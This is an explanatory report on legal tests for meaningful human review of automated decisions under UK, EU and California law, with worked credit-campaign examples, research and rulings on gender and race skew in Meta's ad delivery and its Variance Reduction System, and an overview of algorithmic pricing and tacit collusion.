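| What the person must understand | Enough to be competent | The system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | How to interpret and use the output | The system's capacities and limits, and its output |
| What the person must weigh | All the relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information | Not specified |
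| Review of each decision before it takes effect | Implied | Yes | Implied | No |
| Awareness of automation bias | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Power to stop the whole system | No | No | No | Yes |
| Result of meeting the test | Article 22 does not apply | Articles 22A to 22D do not apply | The automated-decision rules do not apply | The system is still high-risk |

The last row matters most to a business. Meeting one of the first three tests exempts a decision from a set of rules. In California this works even for simple screening tools, according to the employment law firm Littler. Human review does not exempt a decision from the AI Act, so a lender whose staff carefully review every application still has to meet the Act's duties once they start to apply in December 2027.

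A lender can have excellent oversight under the AI Act and still make solely automated decisions, because someone can watch a dashboard and be able to halt the software without reviewing anyone's application. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists as a myth the belief that human supervision means a decision isn't automated, according to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025).

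### Involvement that falls short

#### Designing the system

The ICO doesn't count choosing a scoring system's data, model and goal as meaningful human involvement in its decisions, because that work happens long before the software makes a decision about anyone. The designer of a credit model has never heard of the woman buying the electric bicycle and can't ask her why she missed a payment in March. If design work counted, one could argue that every automated decision has a human behind it.

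The ICO's view that software applying a fixed rule makes no decision of its own need not extend to scoring models. When a shop decides not to accept a certain payment card, the person who writes the rule knows what will happen to everyone holding that card. But the designer of a scoring model doesn't know who will score below the threshold, because the model calculates each score later from that person's data.

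#### Entering the data

Suppose a bank clerk types a customer's income, rent and debts into a form, and software then refuses the loan. A person handled the case throughout and may even have met the customer, but the clerk only supplied facts, and the software made the decision. In the ICO's view, the rules therefore still apply if the effect is significant.

#### Spot-checking the output

The law protects each person separately. If a manager reviews only every twentieth decision, no one has considered the cases of the other nineteen people, however good the review is.

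Checking a sample is useful for finding out how well the system works. The EDPS includes it for that purpose in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), giving 10% of the logs as an example. The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves, and states that it is not a compliance test. A business could follow the advice on sampling and still be making solely automated decisions about everyone.

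#### Reviewing a decision on request

A bank's decisions can still be solely automated even if any customer can ask for a person to intervene. Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to human intervention after certain decisions, but only where those decisions are solely automated. If offering intervention were enough to change that, a bank that offered it would no longer have to.

California uses nearly the same standard for human review before a decision and on appeal. A person who handles appeals must be able to analyse the output, know how to interpret it and have authority to change the decision, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The automated-decision rules don't apply if such a person steps in before the decision, but they do if the person steps in only on appeal, although the business may then not have to let people opt out.

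#### Why timing matters

The ICO insists on review before a decision takes effect because the reviewer can still change it then. In one of its examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. The manager therefore makes the decision. If the system sent the warning itself and the manager only read the complaints, the software would have made the decision.

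Late review can also fail to undo harm. Uber's drivers lost their income from the platform while their accounts were blocked, and reopening an account doesn't replace that income. A customer whose loan is refused automatically and then approved on review a month later may already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

Calling the first result "provisional" probably wouldn't help much. If a bank emails a refusal at noon and has someone check it the next morning, the customer has already received a decision. The bank would do better to hold the email until someone has checked the refusal.

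### What an effective reviewer needs

The legal tests list what a reviewer must have without fully explaining why those things matter. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), an interdisciplinary paper, treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. A person can reliably reduce a risk only if they can do something about it, know about it, are in control of their own actions, and want to reduce it.

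Suppose that the marketing manager who runs a bank's credit-limit campaign also oversees the software that picks the customers.

#### Causal power

The overseer must have causal power, which means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A marketing manager has this power if she can take a customer off the list before the offer goes out, but not if she can only send a note that the data team reads after the campaign. Sterz and colleagues call such ineffective choices "pseudo-options", and their examples include a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default.

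Overseers seem to notice when they have no real choice. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed, and those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. This finding is about how responsible people feel and doesn't show that they oversee any worse. But if a bank gives its manager a button with no effect, she probably won't feel responsible for the results.

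#### Epistemic access

The overseer needs to know enough about the situation to act well in it: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what would happen if she did. A marketing manager who sees only "score 83, offer £2,000" doesn't know enough. She would also need the customer's income and debts, the main reasons for the score and some idea of when the model tends to be wrong.

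The manager also needs to know what data went into the system. Sterz and colleagues point out that the AI Act's list of oversight measures covers the interpretation of outputs but doesn't mention inputs. If the bank's income figures are two years old, she could interpret every score correctly and still approve a higher limit for someone who lost their job last spring.

#### Self-control

An overseer has self-control if she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. She can lose it through lack of sleep, or through boredom when the work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The marketing manager may be alert for the first ten customers and barely reading by the eightieth. In its checklist, the EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes decisions.

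Meaningful involvement also includes freedom from pressure. The EDPS recommends that operators be able to halt a system they suspect is faulty without fear of reprisal. A manager who has the authority to stop a campaign but expects to be blamed for the delay has good reason not to stop it.

#### Fitting intentions

The overseer must also want to do the job properly. The marketing manager is most likely to fail this requirement. If her bonus depends on how many customers accept a higher limit, each offer she stops costs her money. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in a personnel manager who has to invite only the best candidates and also keep the selection fair.

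The legal tests hardly address the reviewer's intentions. The marketing manager could meet all five of the ICO's criteria by reviewing each offer in time, understanding the model, weighing the customer's finances and having full authority to refuse, yet still want to approve everything. Sterz and colleagues find little in the AI Act that directly addresses intentions either, because its text concerns what people do rather than why. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on their four conditions, suggests that more motivating work could make good intentions more likely, but says designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests. A simpler remedy is for the bank to give the review to someone whose pay doesn't depend on sales.

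#### Responsibility and record-keeping

On the account that Sterz and colleagues adopt, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A reviewer without power, knowledge or control can't reduce the risk, and it would be unfair to blame her when something goes wrong. Sterz and colleagues caution against inferring legal responsibility from this, since the law defines it differently from one field to another.

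Record-keeping can weaken human oversight. If a marketing manager has to write a report whenever she overrides the software, but not when she agrees with it, she may let doubtful offers through to avoid writing one. The ICO's advice to record human involvement works better if an approval takes as much writing as a refusal.

All four conditions come in degrees, and the authors say they deliberately left open how much of each is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. This makes the analysis better for showing what is wrong with a review than for certifying that a review is good enough. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) makes a related criticism, that the laws themselves fall short on the quality of oversight.

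### Reviewing 40,000 credit offers

The ICO gives the example of a bank that lets software offer higher credit limits based on marketing potential as well as risk. The decision has no meaningful human involvement because nobody looks at the case before the offer goes out.

The ICO gives no figures, but a simple calculation shows how much staff time involvement would take. Suppose the software selects 40,000 customers and a reviewer spends four minutes on each. A reviewer who does this for six hours a day gets through 90 cases, so the whole campaign takes about 444 reviewer-days. To finish in 20 working days, the bank would need 23 people working only on these reviews.

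The bank could check a 5% sample in about 22 reviewer-days, which would leave 38,000 decisions solely automated. If 3% of the offers, or 1,200, were mistakes, the sample would contain about 60 of them, which is enough to give the bank a good estimate of its error rate. The other 1,140 customers would still get an offer they shouldn't have.

The bank could instead review all 40,000 cases for thirty seconds each. This would take only 56 reviewer-days and look like full human involvement on paper. None of the tests sets a minimum review time, but a reviewer probably could not weigh a customer's income, debts and repayment history in half a minute, so a regulator would have good grounds to call the review token.

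#### The objection from scale

Critics of these tests can fairly object that no large business can meet them. Companies use software because there are too many decisions for people to make, so if only individual review counts as human involvement, they would seem to have to give up the software. Littler concedes that the involvement California requires "may not be practical in some situations". The National Law Review says the work will probably fall to relatively senior people, since they have the authority to change decisions, and a bank has few such people available.

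The objection is right about advertising, since nobody could review each showing of an advertisement. But the law rarely requires such review, because showing an ordinary advertisement isn't a significant decision.

Cost is a weaker reason to avoid human review for credit decisions. If a reviewer costs the bank £30 an hour, a four-minute review costs £2, and reviewing the whole campaign costs £80,000. That total is high for a marketing campaign, but £2 is not much to spend on reviewing a decision to lend someone another £2,000. Speed isn't a strong reason either. Although the software decides in real time, the customer never asked for a higher limit and isn't waiting for an answer. Speed matters more at the bicycle shop's checkout, where a customer who has to wait a day for credit may well go elsewhere.

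A better version of the objection is that the reviews would not be very good. Someone who reviews 90 similar cases a day, most of them fine, is in the position that Sterz and colleagues describe as a threat to self-control, and the evidence on reviewers' performance gives this worry some support. The EDPS adds that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is badly designed and shouldn't be in use. So 23 reviewers would not make up for a poor model, and they would find little to change if the model were very good.

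#### Accepting that the decision is automated

The law doesn't require a person to review each decision. A UK bank can let software decide as long as it provides the required safeguards, including human intervention on request. An EU bank would probably also need explicit consent.

This directs human time to the cases where someone has asked for it. If 2% of the 40,000 customers challenge the outcome, the bank has 800 cases to review. It could spend twenty minutes on each, five times as long as before, and use only 267 hours, a tenth of the original total.

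The people who most need a review may not ask for one. A customer already struggling with debt may be glad of a higher limit and see no reason to complain. If the bank profiled 400,000 people to find its 40,000, the software also decided against 360,000, and few of them will challenge an offer they never saw. Reviewing those cases individually would also be difficult, because at four minutes each it would take another 24,000 hours.

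#### Narrowing what is automated

The bank could also give the software less to decide by using it only to invite customers to apply for a higher limit and having a person assess the applications. If 15% apply, reviewers have 6,000 cases, all from people who want the credit. The invitation is still an automated decision, but a much less serious one than a decision to lend.

Another way is to let the software settle the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to people. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which software proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The software acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. For some tasks, people and software made more accurate decisions together this way than they did otherwise.

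If 6,000 cases were doubtful, the bank could spend ten minutes on each, or 1,000 hours in total. But the other 34,000 decisions would still be solely automated, regardless of the software's confidence, so the bank would need the safeguards for those customers. Sorting also depends on the software correctly identifying uncertain cases. The EDPS lists as a myth the idea that automated decision systems reliably hand over control in unusual situations.

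If the bank uses a fixed rule, the software might not make the decision at all. For example, the bank could raise the credit limit by £200 for every customer who has held a card for five years and asks for an increase. This is close to the ICO's example of a shop that accepts only certain cards. The comparison weakens with every condition the bank adds about spending and repayment, because the software then starts to evaluate the customer.

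#### Supervising the results as a whole

The bank could instead have people track, across all customers, how many fall behind on payments after an increase, how offers differ between men and women, and how often a challenge succeeds. This finds patterns that case-by-case review misses. A reviewer who sees 90 customers a day, each with a plausible score, is unlikely to notice that women are getting lower limits than men with the same income, but an analyst with all 40,000 results could find this in an afternoon.

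This kind of oversight is close to what Article 14 of the AI Act requires, and in *AdTech 3.0* the ICO expects organisations to show more understanding and oversight of their advertising systems as automation increases. But this oversight doesn't make the 40,000 decisions human ones, because nobody considered any individual customer before the bank made the offer. A UK bank that relies on it therefore still needs the safeguards.

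For this campaign, it is probably best to accept that the decisions are automated, give a proper review to anyone who asks, and have someone other than the marketing manager watch the results. This would take far fewer than 444 reviewer-days and protect most customers at least as well. Reviewing every decision makes more sense where decisions are few and mistakes are hard to undo, as with the lender that gets twelve applications a day. At four minutes each, that lender's reviews take 48 minutes a day, and it could easily spend longer on them.

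## Who decides which people see an advertisement

Targeting sets who is eligible to see an advertisement, but the platform's delivery software picks which of those people see it. A manager can therefore check a target audience carefully, approve it, and still not know who the advertisement will reach.

Who sees an advertisement rarely matters when the product is a bicycle, but it matters much more for jobs, housing and credit, where the law forbids discrimination. Most of the evidence on ad delivery comes from those fields, and nearly all of it concerns Meta.

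### How an auction can skew a neutral audience

Suppose the bicycle shop needs a mechanic and advertises the job on Facebook to all adults within thirty kilometres, half of them men and half women. Each time one of these people opens Facebook, Meta holds an auction among the advertisements that target that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

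Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. The quality score rates the ad's wording and picture. Advertisers usually set only a budget and let Meta bid for them, so Meta's software controls the bid as well as the other two numbers, and the advertiser sees none of them.

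Suppose a shop bids €2 per click, its quality score is worth €0.01, and Meta predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. The total value is then €0.07 for a man (2 × 0.03 + 0.01) and €0.05 for a woman. If the best rival advertisement is always worth €0.06, the shop wins every auction for a man and loses every one for a woman, so a difference of one percentage point in predicted click rates produces an all-male audience.

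Real rivals vary, which reduces the effect. If the best rival advertisement is equally likely to be worth any amount from zero to €0.10, the shop wins 70% of the auctions for men and 50% of those for women. About 58% of the showings then go to men, if men and women are online equally often.

Other advertisers can cause the same skew, even if nobody cares whether the mechanic is a man. Suppose men and women are equally likely to click, so the job advertisement is worth €0.06 for everyone, but rivals pay more to reach women, with bids ranging up to €0.14 in total value. The shop wins 60% of the auctions for men and 43% of those for women, and about 58% of the showings again go to men.

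### The experiments of 2019 and 2021

Ali, Korolova and colleagues showed both effects on Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements, keeping the targeting constant while varying the budget or the content.

To test the effect of competition between advertisers, researchers ran the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people it reached at very low budgets and under 45% at high budgets. This fits the idea that women cost more to reach, so an advertiser with little money loses more of the auctions to show them advertisements. A small firm may therefore reach a different audience from a large one without choosing to.

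An advertisement's content mattered more. One about bodybuilding reached an audience over 75% male, and one about cosmetics reached an audience over 90% female, although neither was targeted by gender. Most of this difference came from the picture. With a blank image and no text, the audiences were 48% and 40% male, respectively.

Facebook might have been learning from viewers' clicks, so the researchers made pictures that were 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but software could still read the image data. When the ads targeted all US adults, the audience was about 60% male for the invisible "masculine" pictures and about 45% male for the "feminine" ones. Viewers couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook was almost certainly classifying the images automatically.

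The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, targeting the same audience at the same time and with the same budget. In the most extreme cases, the people who were shown the advertisements were 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. The advertisements all faced the same competition, so rival bids can't explain these differences.

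Facebook doesn't report the race of an audience, so Ali and colleagues inferred it from where the advertisements appeared. They built their target list from North Carolina voter records, using white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. About 10% of the deliveries fell outside those regions. They caution that their results apply to their own advertisements, not to job advertisements in general.

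#### Were the audiences just better qualified?

A platform could answer that its software was finding the people best suited to each job. This would be a serious defence, because US employment law allows employers to prefer qualified people. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) presents a test of this defence.

The researchers paired jobs that have similar requirements but different workforces. Domino's and Instacart both need delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. If a platform chose who saw the advertisements only by their qualifications, the two advertisements should reach about the same share of women. The researchers also paired software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. They ran each pair of advertisements for three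 separate audiences on both Facebook and LinkedIn, with a budget of $50 per advertisement.

On Facebook, the audiences differed significantly in all nine comparisons, and the differences matched the existing workforces. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons was significant, and only barely. This result is somewhat less certain because the researchers inferred gender from location, and LinkedIn withheld the location of 31% to 43% of recipients. Still, it suggests that an advertising auction doesn't have to reproduce the existing workforce.

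The employer's choice of goal made some difference. In the nine comparisons, the researchers had asked Facebook for conversions, meaning people likely to apply. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps narrowed, but seven of the nine were still significant.

The test rules out qualifications as the explanation, but women may have been more interested in Instacart than in Domino's. Facebook has defended its ad delivery on this ground, with a spokesperson telling the campaign group Global Witness that the system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in". Interest is a good enough reason to show country fans an advertisement for country music, but a poor basis for deciding who sees a job advertisement. A woman who would like to deliver pizzas is judged by what other women have clicked on, and each workforce tends to stay as it is.

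### The Dutch and French rulings

These experiments are old, and Meta has since changed its advertising systems. Two European rulings relied on more recent evidence. In 2022 and 2023, Global Witness paid to show real job advertisements with neutral wording and pictures on Facebook in several countries. Men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

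Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took these results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On 18 February 2025 the Institute ruled that Meta's Irish company had indirectly discriminated by gender. Indirect discrimination means applying a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group.

According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Institute reasoned that showing job advertisements is a service under Dutch equal-treatment law, so Meta must provide it without discriminating. The test results were enough to create a presumption of discrimination. Meta then had to rebut that presumption and did not. The Institute added that Meta must monitor how far its algorithm stereotypes people and take measures to neutralise this.

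Carlotta Dotto of CNN reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Meta acknowledged during the case that gender can be one of the data points in its algorithm. Meta bars employers from targeting job advertisements by gender in the US, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories, but its delivery software may still use gender to choose who sees them.

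France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. It recommended that Meta make job advertising non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report its measures. Meta rejected the ruling in November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a spokesperson said in NDTV's version of the story.

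Neither ruling forces Meta to change anything. The Dutch ruling isn't legally binding, although a court would have to consider it if the case went further, and the French ruling only made recommendations. *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Anadolu Ajansı's October 2026 interview with Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, mentions no later ruling in either country. Bannor said the Dutch institute had not found age discrimination, although the tests also showed differences by age. Meta had argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

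Both rulings were against the platform. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*, a report on similar tests in Europe, warned that advertisers who use such systems could also be breaking the law. How the platform and the advertiser share liability is a separate question. For now, the rulings give an employer good reason to check who sees its advertisements.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

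In the US, Meta's 2022 settlement with the Department of Justice over discrimination in housing advertisements required the company to build a delivery system that makes the people who see an advertisement more closely resemble those eligible to see it. Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) and later extended it voluntarily to job and credit advertisements.

Meta requires advertisers to declare when an advertisement belongs to one of these categories, and the declaration activates VRS. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a paper on skewed delivery, points out that advertisers can also apply the label to other campaigns just to get the adjustment.

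While the advertisement runs, VRS periodically measures its audience and adjusts the bid. In the auction for the mechanic's job, the advertisement was worth €0.07 for a man and €0.05 for a woman. If VRS raised the bid for women from €2 to €3, the value for a woman would also be €0.07 (3 × 0.02 + 0.01). In practice, VRS doesn't receive each viewer's gender or race. A model uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest audience measurement to predict whether raising or lowering the bid will reduce the gap.

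#### The formula and the targets

VRS compares two ratios for each group:

- The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the advertisements, from any advertiser, that Meta showed to the eligible audience in the previous 30 days.
- The delivery ratio is the group's share of the showings of this particular advertisement.

The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

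Suppose a landlord's target audience contains 100,000 men and 100,000 women. Over the past month Meta showed each man 600 advertisements and each woman 900, because the women used Facebook more. The eligible ratio is therefore 40% men and 60% women. If Meta shows the landlord's advertisement 2,800 times to men and 7,200 times to women, the delivery ratio is 28% men and 72% women. The variance is ½ × (0.12 + 0.12) = 0.12, or 12%. Meta would have to move 1,200 showings from women to men to match the eligible ratio. The formula halves the sum because each misplaced showing counts twice, as one too many for women and one too few for men.

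With this baseline, an equal split between men and women would oddly give the landlord's advertisement a variance of 10%, while a 40–60 split would give it zero.

For race, the formula covers four groups: African American, Hispanic, White and everyone else. Meta estimates race from people's surnames and postcodes, since users don't report it, and takes gender from what people have entered in their profiles.

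The settlement didn't require every advertisement to meet the thresholds. It set coverage targets, the share of housing advertisements that had to meet them in each four-month reporting period:

| Times shown | Gender variance of 5% or less | Gender variance of 10% or less | Race variance of 5% or less | Race variance of 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 84.5% | 91.7% | 61.0% | 81.0% |
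| 300 or more | 78.3% | 90.2% | 56.8% | 80.1% |

An outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, checks Meta's compliance. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies. Because it has no access to Meta's internal data and doesn't run advertisements of its own, it can find errors in the arithmetic much more easily than errors in the totals.

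#### What an outside test found

Imana and colleagues ran six of their own advertisements for their 2025 evaluation, including ones for a hair product, golf, universities and insurance. They ran each one twice for 24 hours with a budget of $20, once labelled as housing, so that VRS applied, and once without the label. None was actually for housing, because Meta can reject a housing advertisement that lacks the label. They made 36 paired comparisons.

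VRS did what the settlement required. Without it, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. There was less to correct for gender, where the variance was already under 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the VRS advertisements. This assumes that VRS works, which biases the result slightly in its favor. Even so, the hair product's audience changed a great deal, from 60–65% Black without VRS to 43–44% with it.

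VRS reduced the number of people an advertisement reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, the audience became more balanced, but both groups saw less of the advertisement. Baumann (2025) warns more generally in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that constraints meant to make a system fairer can leave some groups worse off.

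The voluntary extension looks weaker. When the researchers labelled the hair product as a job or credit advertisement, its audience was still 55–60% Black and the variance stayed above 10%. The evidence is limited to one advertisement and three audiences, but it gives employers little reason to assume that the job label has solved the problem.

The settlement's terms also leave room for results that few people would call fair:

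- They count showings, not people. With an even baseline, showing an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives zero variance.
- They count large and small advertisements equally. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, leaving out the largest 19%, as the 81% race target would allow, exempts 78.9% of all showings. The researchers offer this as a possibility and don't accuse Meta of doing it.

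Meta doesn't tell advertisers what it bid for each person, how VRS changed the bids or what the change cost them. A landlord who pays 12% more to reach people therefore can't tell whether the reason is VRS, stronger competition or a dull photograph.

The extra cost may not be necessary. The researchers also tried splitting the $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than VRS did for the same money. Most advertisers couldn't do this themselves because they don't know the race of the people they target, but Meta could do it for them using the estimates it already makes. Splitting a budget would also suit an advertiser that wants its audience to match the local population, a goal that *Into the Unknown* notes VRS doesn't serve.

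### Limits that human review cannot lift

Some advertising is unlawful even if a person reviews it carefully. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, forbids platforms to show people advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as their health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation. Platforms also may not show a user advertisements based on profiling when they are reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Neither ban has an exception for consent, but small platforms are largely exempt from both.

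The bans apply only to advertising based on profiling. A shop can still advertise children's bicycles beside a video about cycling, because that placement depends on the video, not on who is watching. The ban on using sensitive data also does not cover gender or age, so it would not have stopped the ad delivery that the Dutch and French watchdogs objected to. That is why they relied on equality law.

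Article 21 of the GDPR gives individuals the right to object to direct marketing. If the woman who asked for a brochure objects, the shop must stop using her data for direct marketing, including any profiling for that purpose. A business can argue that its own interests outweigh a person's objection to some other uses of data, but not to direct marketing. A manager therefore cannot override her objection, even if he is sure that she would love the new model.

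In practice the shop has to remove her from any customer list it uploads to a platform, including lists that the platform uses to find similar people. She may still see the shop's advertisement if the platform selects her from its own data. To stop that, she would have to send an objection to the platform.

### Is approving the target audience a form of oversight?

Approving the target audience is arguably not enough oversight. A business should be able to account for whom its advertising reaches, but delivery software determines which people in the target audience see an advertisement, and the business can neither see nor change that selection. Even if a manager approves the audience, nobody has overseen which of those people see the advertisement.

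Whether a business owes anyone such an account depends on what it is advertising. A shop that puts up a poster at a bus stop doesn't know who reads it, but everyone there can. Delivery software passes over particular people because of predictions about them. This is harmless when the advertisement is for a bicycle, but when it is for a job, equality law already applies to the outcome, and from December 2027 the AI Act will treat software that targets job advertisements as high-risk.

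The advertiser also influences the software's choice, because it supplies the picture, the budget and the goal, and the experiments found that each of these shifts the audience. An employer that illustrates a mechanic's job with a photograph of a man has probably helped to produce a male audience, but it can't tell how much of the skew it caused.

Businesses can see some information about who is shown their advertisements, but how much depends on the platform. Meta reports an advertisement's audience by age, gender and location while the campaign is still running, so an employer can notice that 85% of its audience is female. Meta doesn't report race, or the predictions and bids that led to the result. In 2021, an employer advertising on LinkedIn could not have noticed a gender imbalance from LinkedIn's reports, which gave job titles and industries but not gender.

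Advertisers can also test delivery from outside, as the researchers did with no special access. The bicycle shop could run a general advertisement for itself alongside the one for the mechanic, with the same audience, budget and goal, and compare the share of women in each. The 2021 study used a standard test for whether such a difference could be chance:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

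Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of women in the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the share of women in both combined. A Z above 1.96 means that chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. If each advertisement reaches 2,000 people, and women make up 52% of one audience and 38% of the other, Z is about 8.9, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the skew. If each reaches only 50 people, the same percentages give a Z of 1.4, and the gap could plausibly be due to chance.

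So testing is a good reply for a large employer but a weaker one for a small shop. The simple comparison is cheap, but it can't separate the effects of the picture, the competition and Meta's predictions. Imana and colleagues spent almost $5,000 and several months on their study. Testing for race also requires a list of people whose race the advertiser already knows, and a shop shouldn't normally have one.

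The shop has less power to change the result than to see it. It can stop the campaign, replace the picture, raise the budget or ask Meta to optimise for reach instead of applications. It can't ask Meta to show the job to more women, because Meta doesn't allow employers to target by gender. Within those limits, a manager who watches the results and is ready to stop the campaign has some oversight of the audience, unlike one who only approves the targeting.

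Monitoring may also come too late for people the software has already passed over, because the shop could fill the job within a week. An employer that wants everyone to have a chance should also advertise somewhere that doesn't select who sees the advertisement, even if only on a card in the shop window.

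## Prices and discounts set by algorithms

Once an advertisement has brought someone to the shop, software may also choose the price she sees. Algorithmic pricing covers three practices, which raise different legal problems:

- **Dynamic pricing:** the price follows demand, stock or the season, and everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same price. A bicycle shop might charge €2,400 in May and €2,150 in November.
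- **Personalised pricing:** the price follows the customer's data. US campaigners call this surveillance pricing, which Schwartz (2026), in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, describes as offering two people the same product at two different prices.
- **Coordination:** rival sellers' software keeps prices above the level that competition would produce, with or without an agreement between the sellers.

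The same app can do more than one of these. A ride-hailing company prices dynamically when it raises every fare in the rain. But a whistleblower alleged that one such company charged people more when their phone batteries were low, which would be personalised pricing (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*).

Setting an ordinary price is rarely a significant decision under Article 22, so the limits on pricing come mostly from consumer and competition law. Few of those limits depend on whether a person approved the price.

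### What buyers can gain

Software can adjust prices to demand much faster than people can. A shop that reviews its prices once a month may keep winter bicycles at full price for weeks after customers stop buying them, while software could cut the price the next day. Buyers benefit from such cuts, but they also pay more when demand rises.

Personalised pricing can also help some buyers. Suppose a bicycle costs the shop €2,000, and one customer would pay up to €2,500 for it and another up to €2,150. If the shop must charge everyone the same price, it earns most at €2,500, making €500 from one sale rather than €300 from two sales at €2,150. With personal prices, the second customer can buy a bicycle too, and the first pays no more than before.

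But if the second customer would pay €2,300, the best single price is €2,300, which makes a €600 profit from two sales. The only effect of personal pricing would then be to raise the first customer's price by €200. Personal pricing increases the shop's profit in both cases, so the shop can't tell from its profit whether its customers are better off.

### How two shops can keep a price high

Suppose two shops sell the same bicycle, which costs each of them €2,000. Every month 80 customers buy from whichever shop is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices match. To keep things simple, each shop can charge only €2,400 or €2,300. Their monthly profits are:

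| | Shop B charges €2,400 | Shop B charges €2,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop A charges €2,400 | A €16,000, B €16,000 | A €0, B €24,000 |
| Shop A charges €2,300 | A €24,000, B €0 | A €12,000, B €12,000 |

If the shops competed for only one month, each would do better at €2,300 whatever the other did, so both would charge €2,300.

Now suppose they compete every month, and each charges €2,400 until the other undercuts it, then €2,300 from then on. A shop that undercuts gains €8,000 in the first month and loses €4,000 in every later month. Let δ be the value today of a euro earned next month. Undercutting doesn't pay if

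16,000 / (1 − δ) ≥ 24,000 + 12,000δ / (1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3. Two shops that value a euro received next month at 67 cents or more today can therefore keep the price at €2,400 without communicating. At that price, their customers pay a total of €8,000 more a month.

Software makes this easier because it reacts quickly. If the rival matches a price cut after one day instead of a month, the shop that cut its price gains only about €267. It then makes about €133 a day less than it did at the old price, so the gain is gone two days later.

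*Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that collusion in US law requires an agreement, so keeping prices high in this way without communicating is generally lawful. The algorithmic pricing cases that have reached US courts have involved alleged agreements. In one, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to apply them.

### Experiments with learning algorithms

Nobody has to program the matching rule, because software may learn something like it by trial and error. Many experiments use Q-learning, in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation. After every round it updates the estimate for the price it has just tried:

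new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ is again the value of later profit.

In the best-known experiment, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs set prices for competing sellers over many rounds, with constant costs and products that customers saw as similar but not identical. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They also learned to respond to a price cut by lowering prices temporarily, then returning to the high ones.

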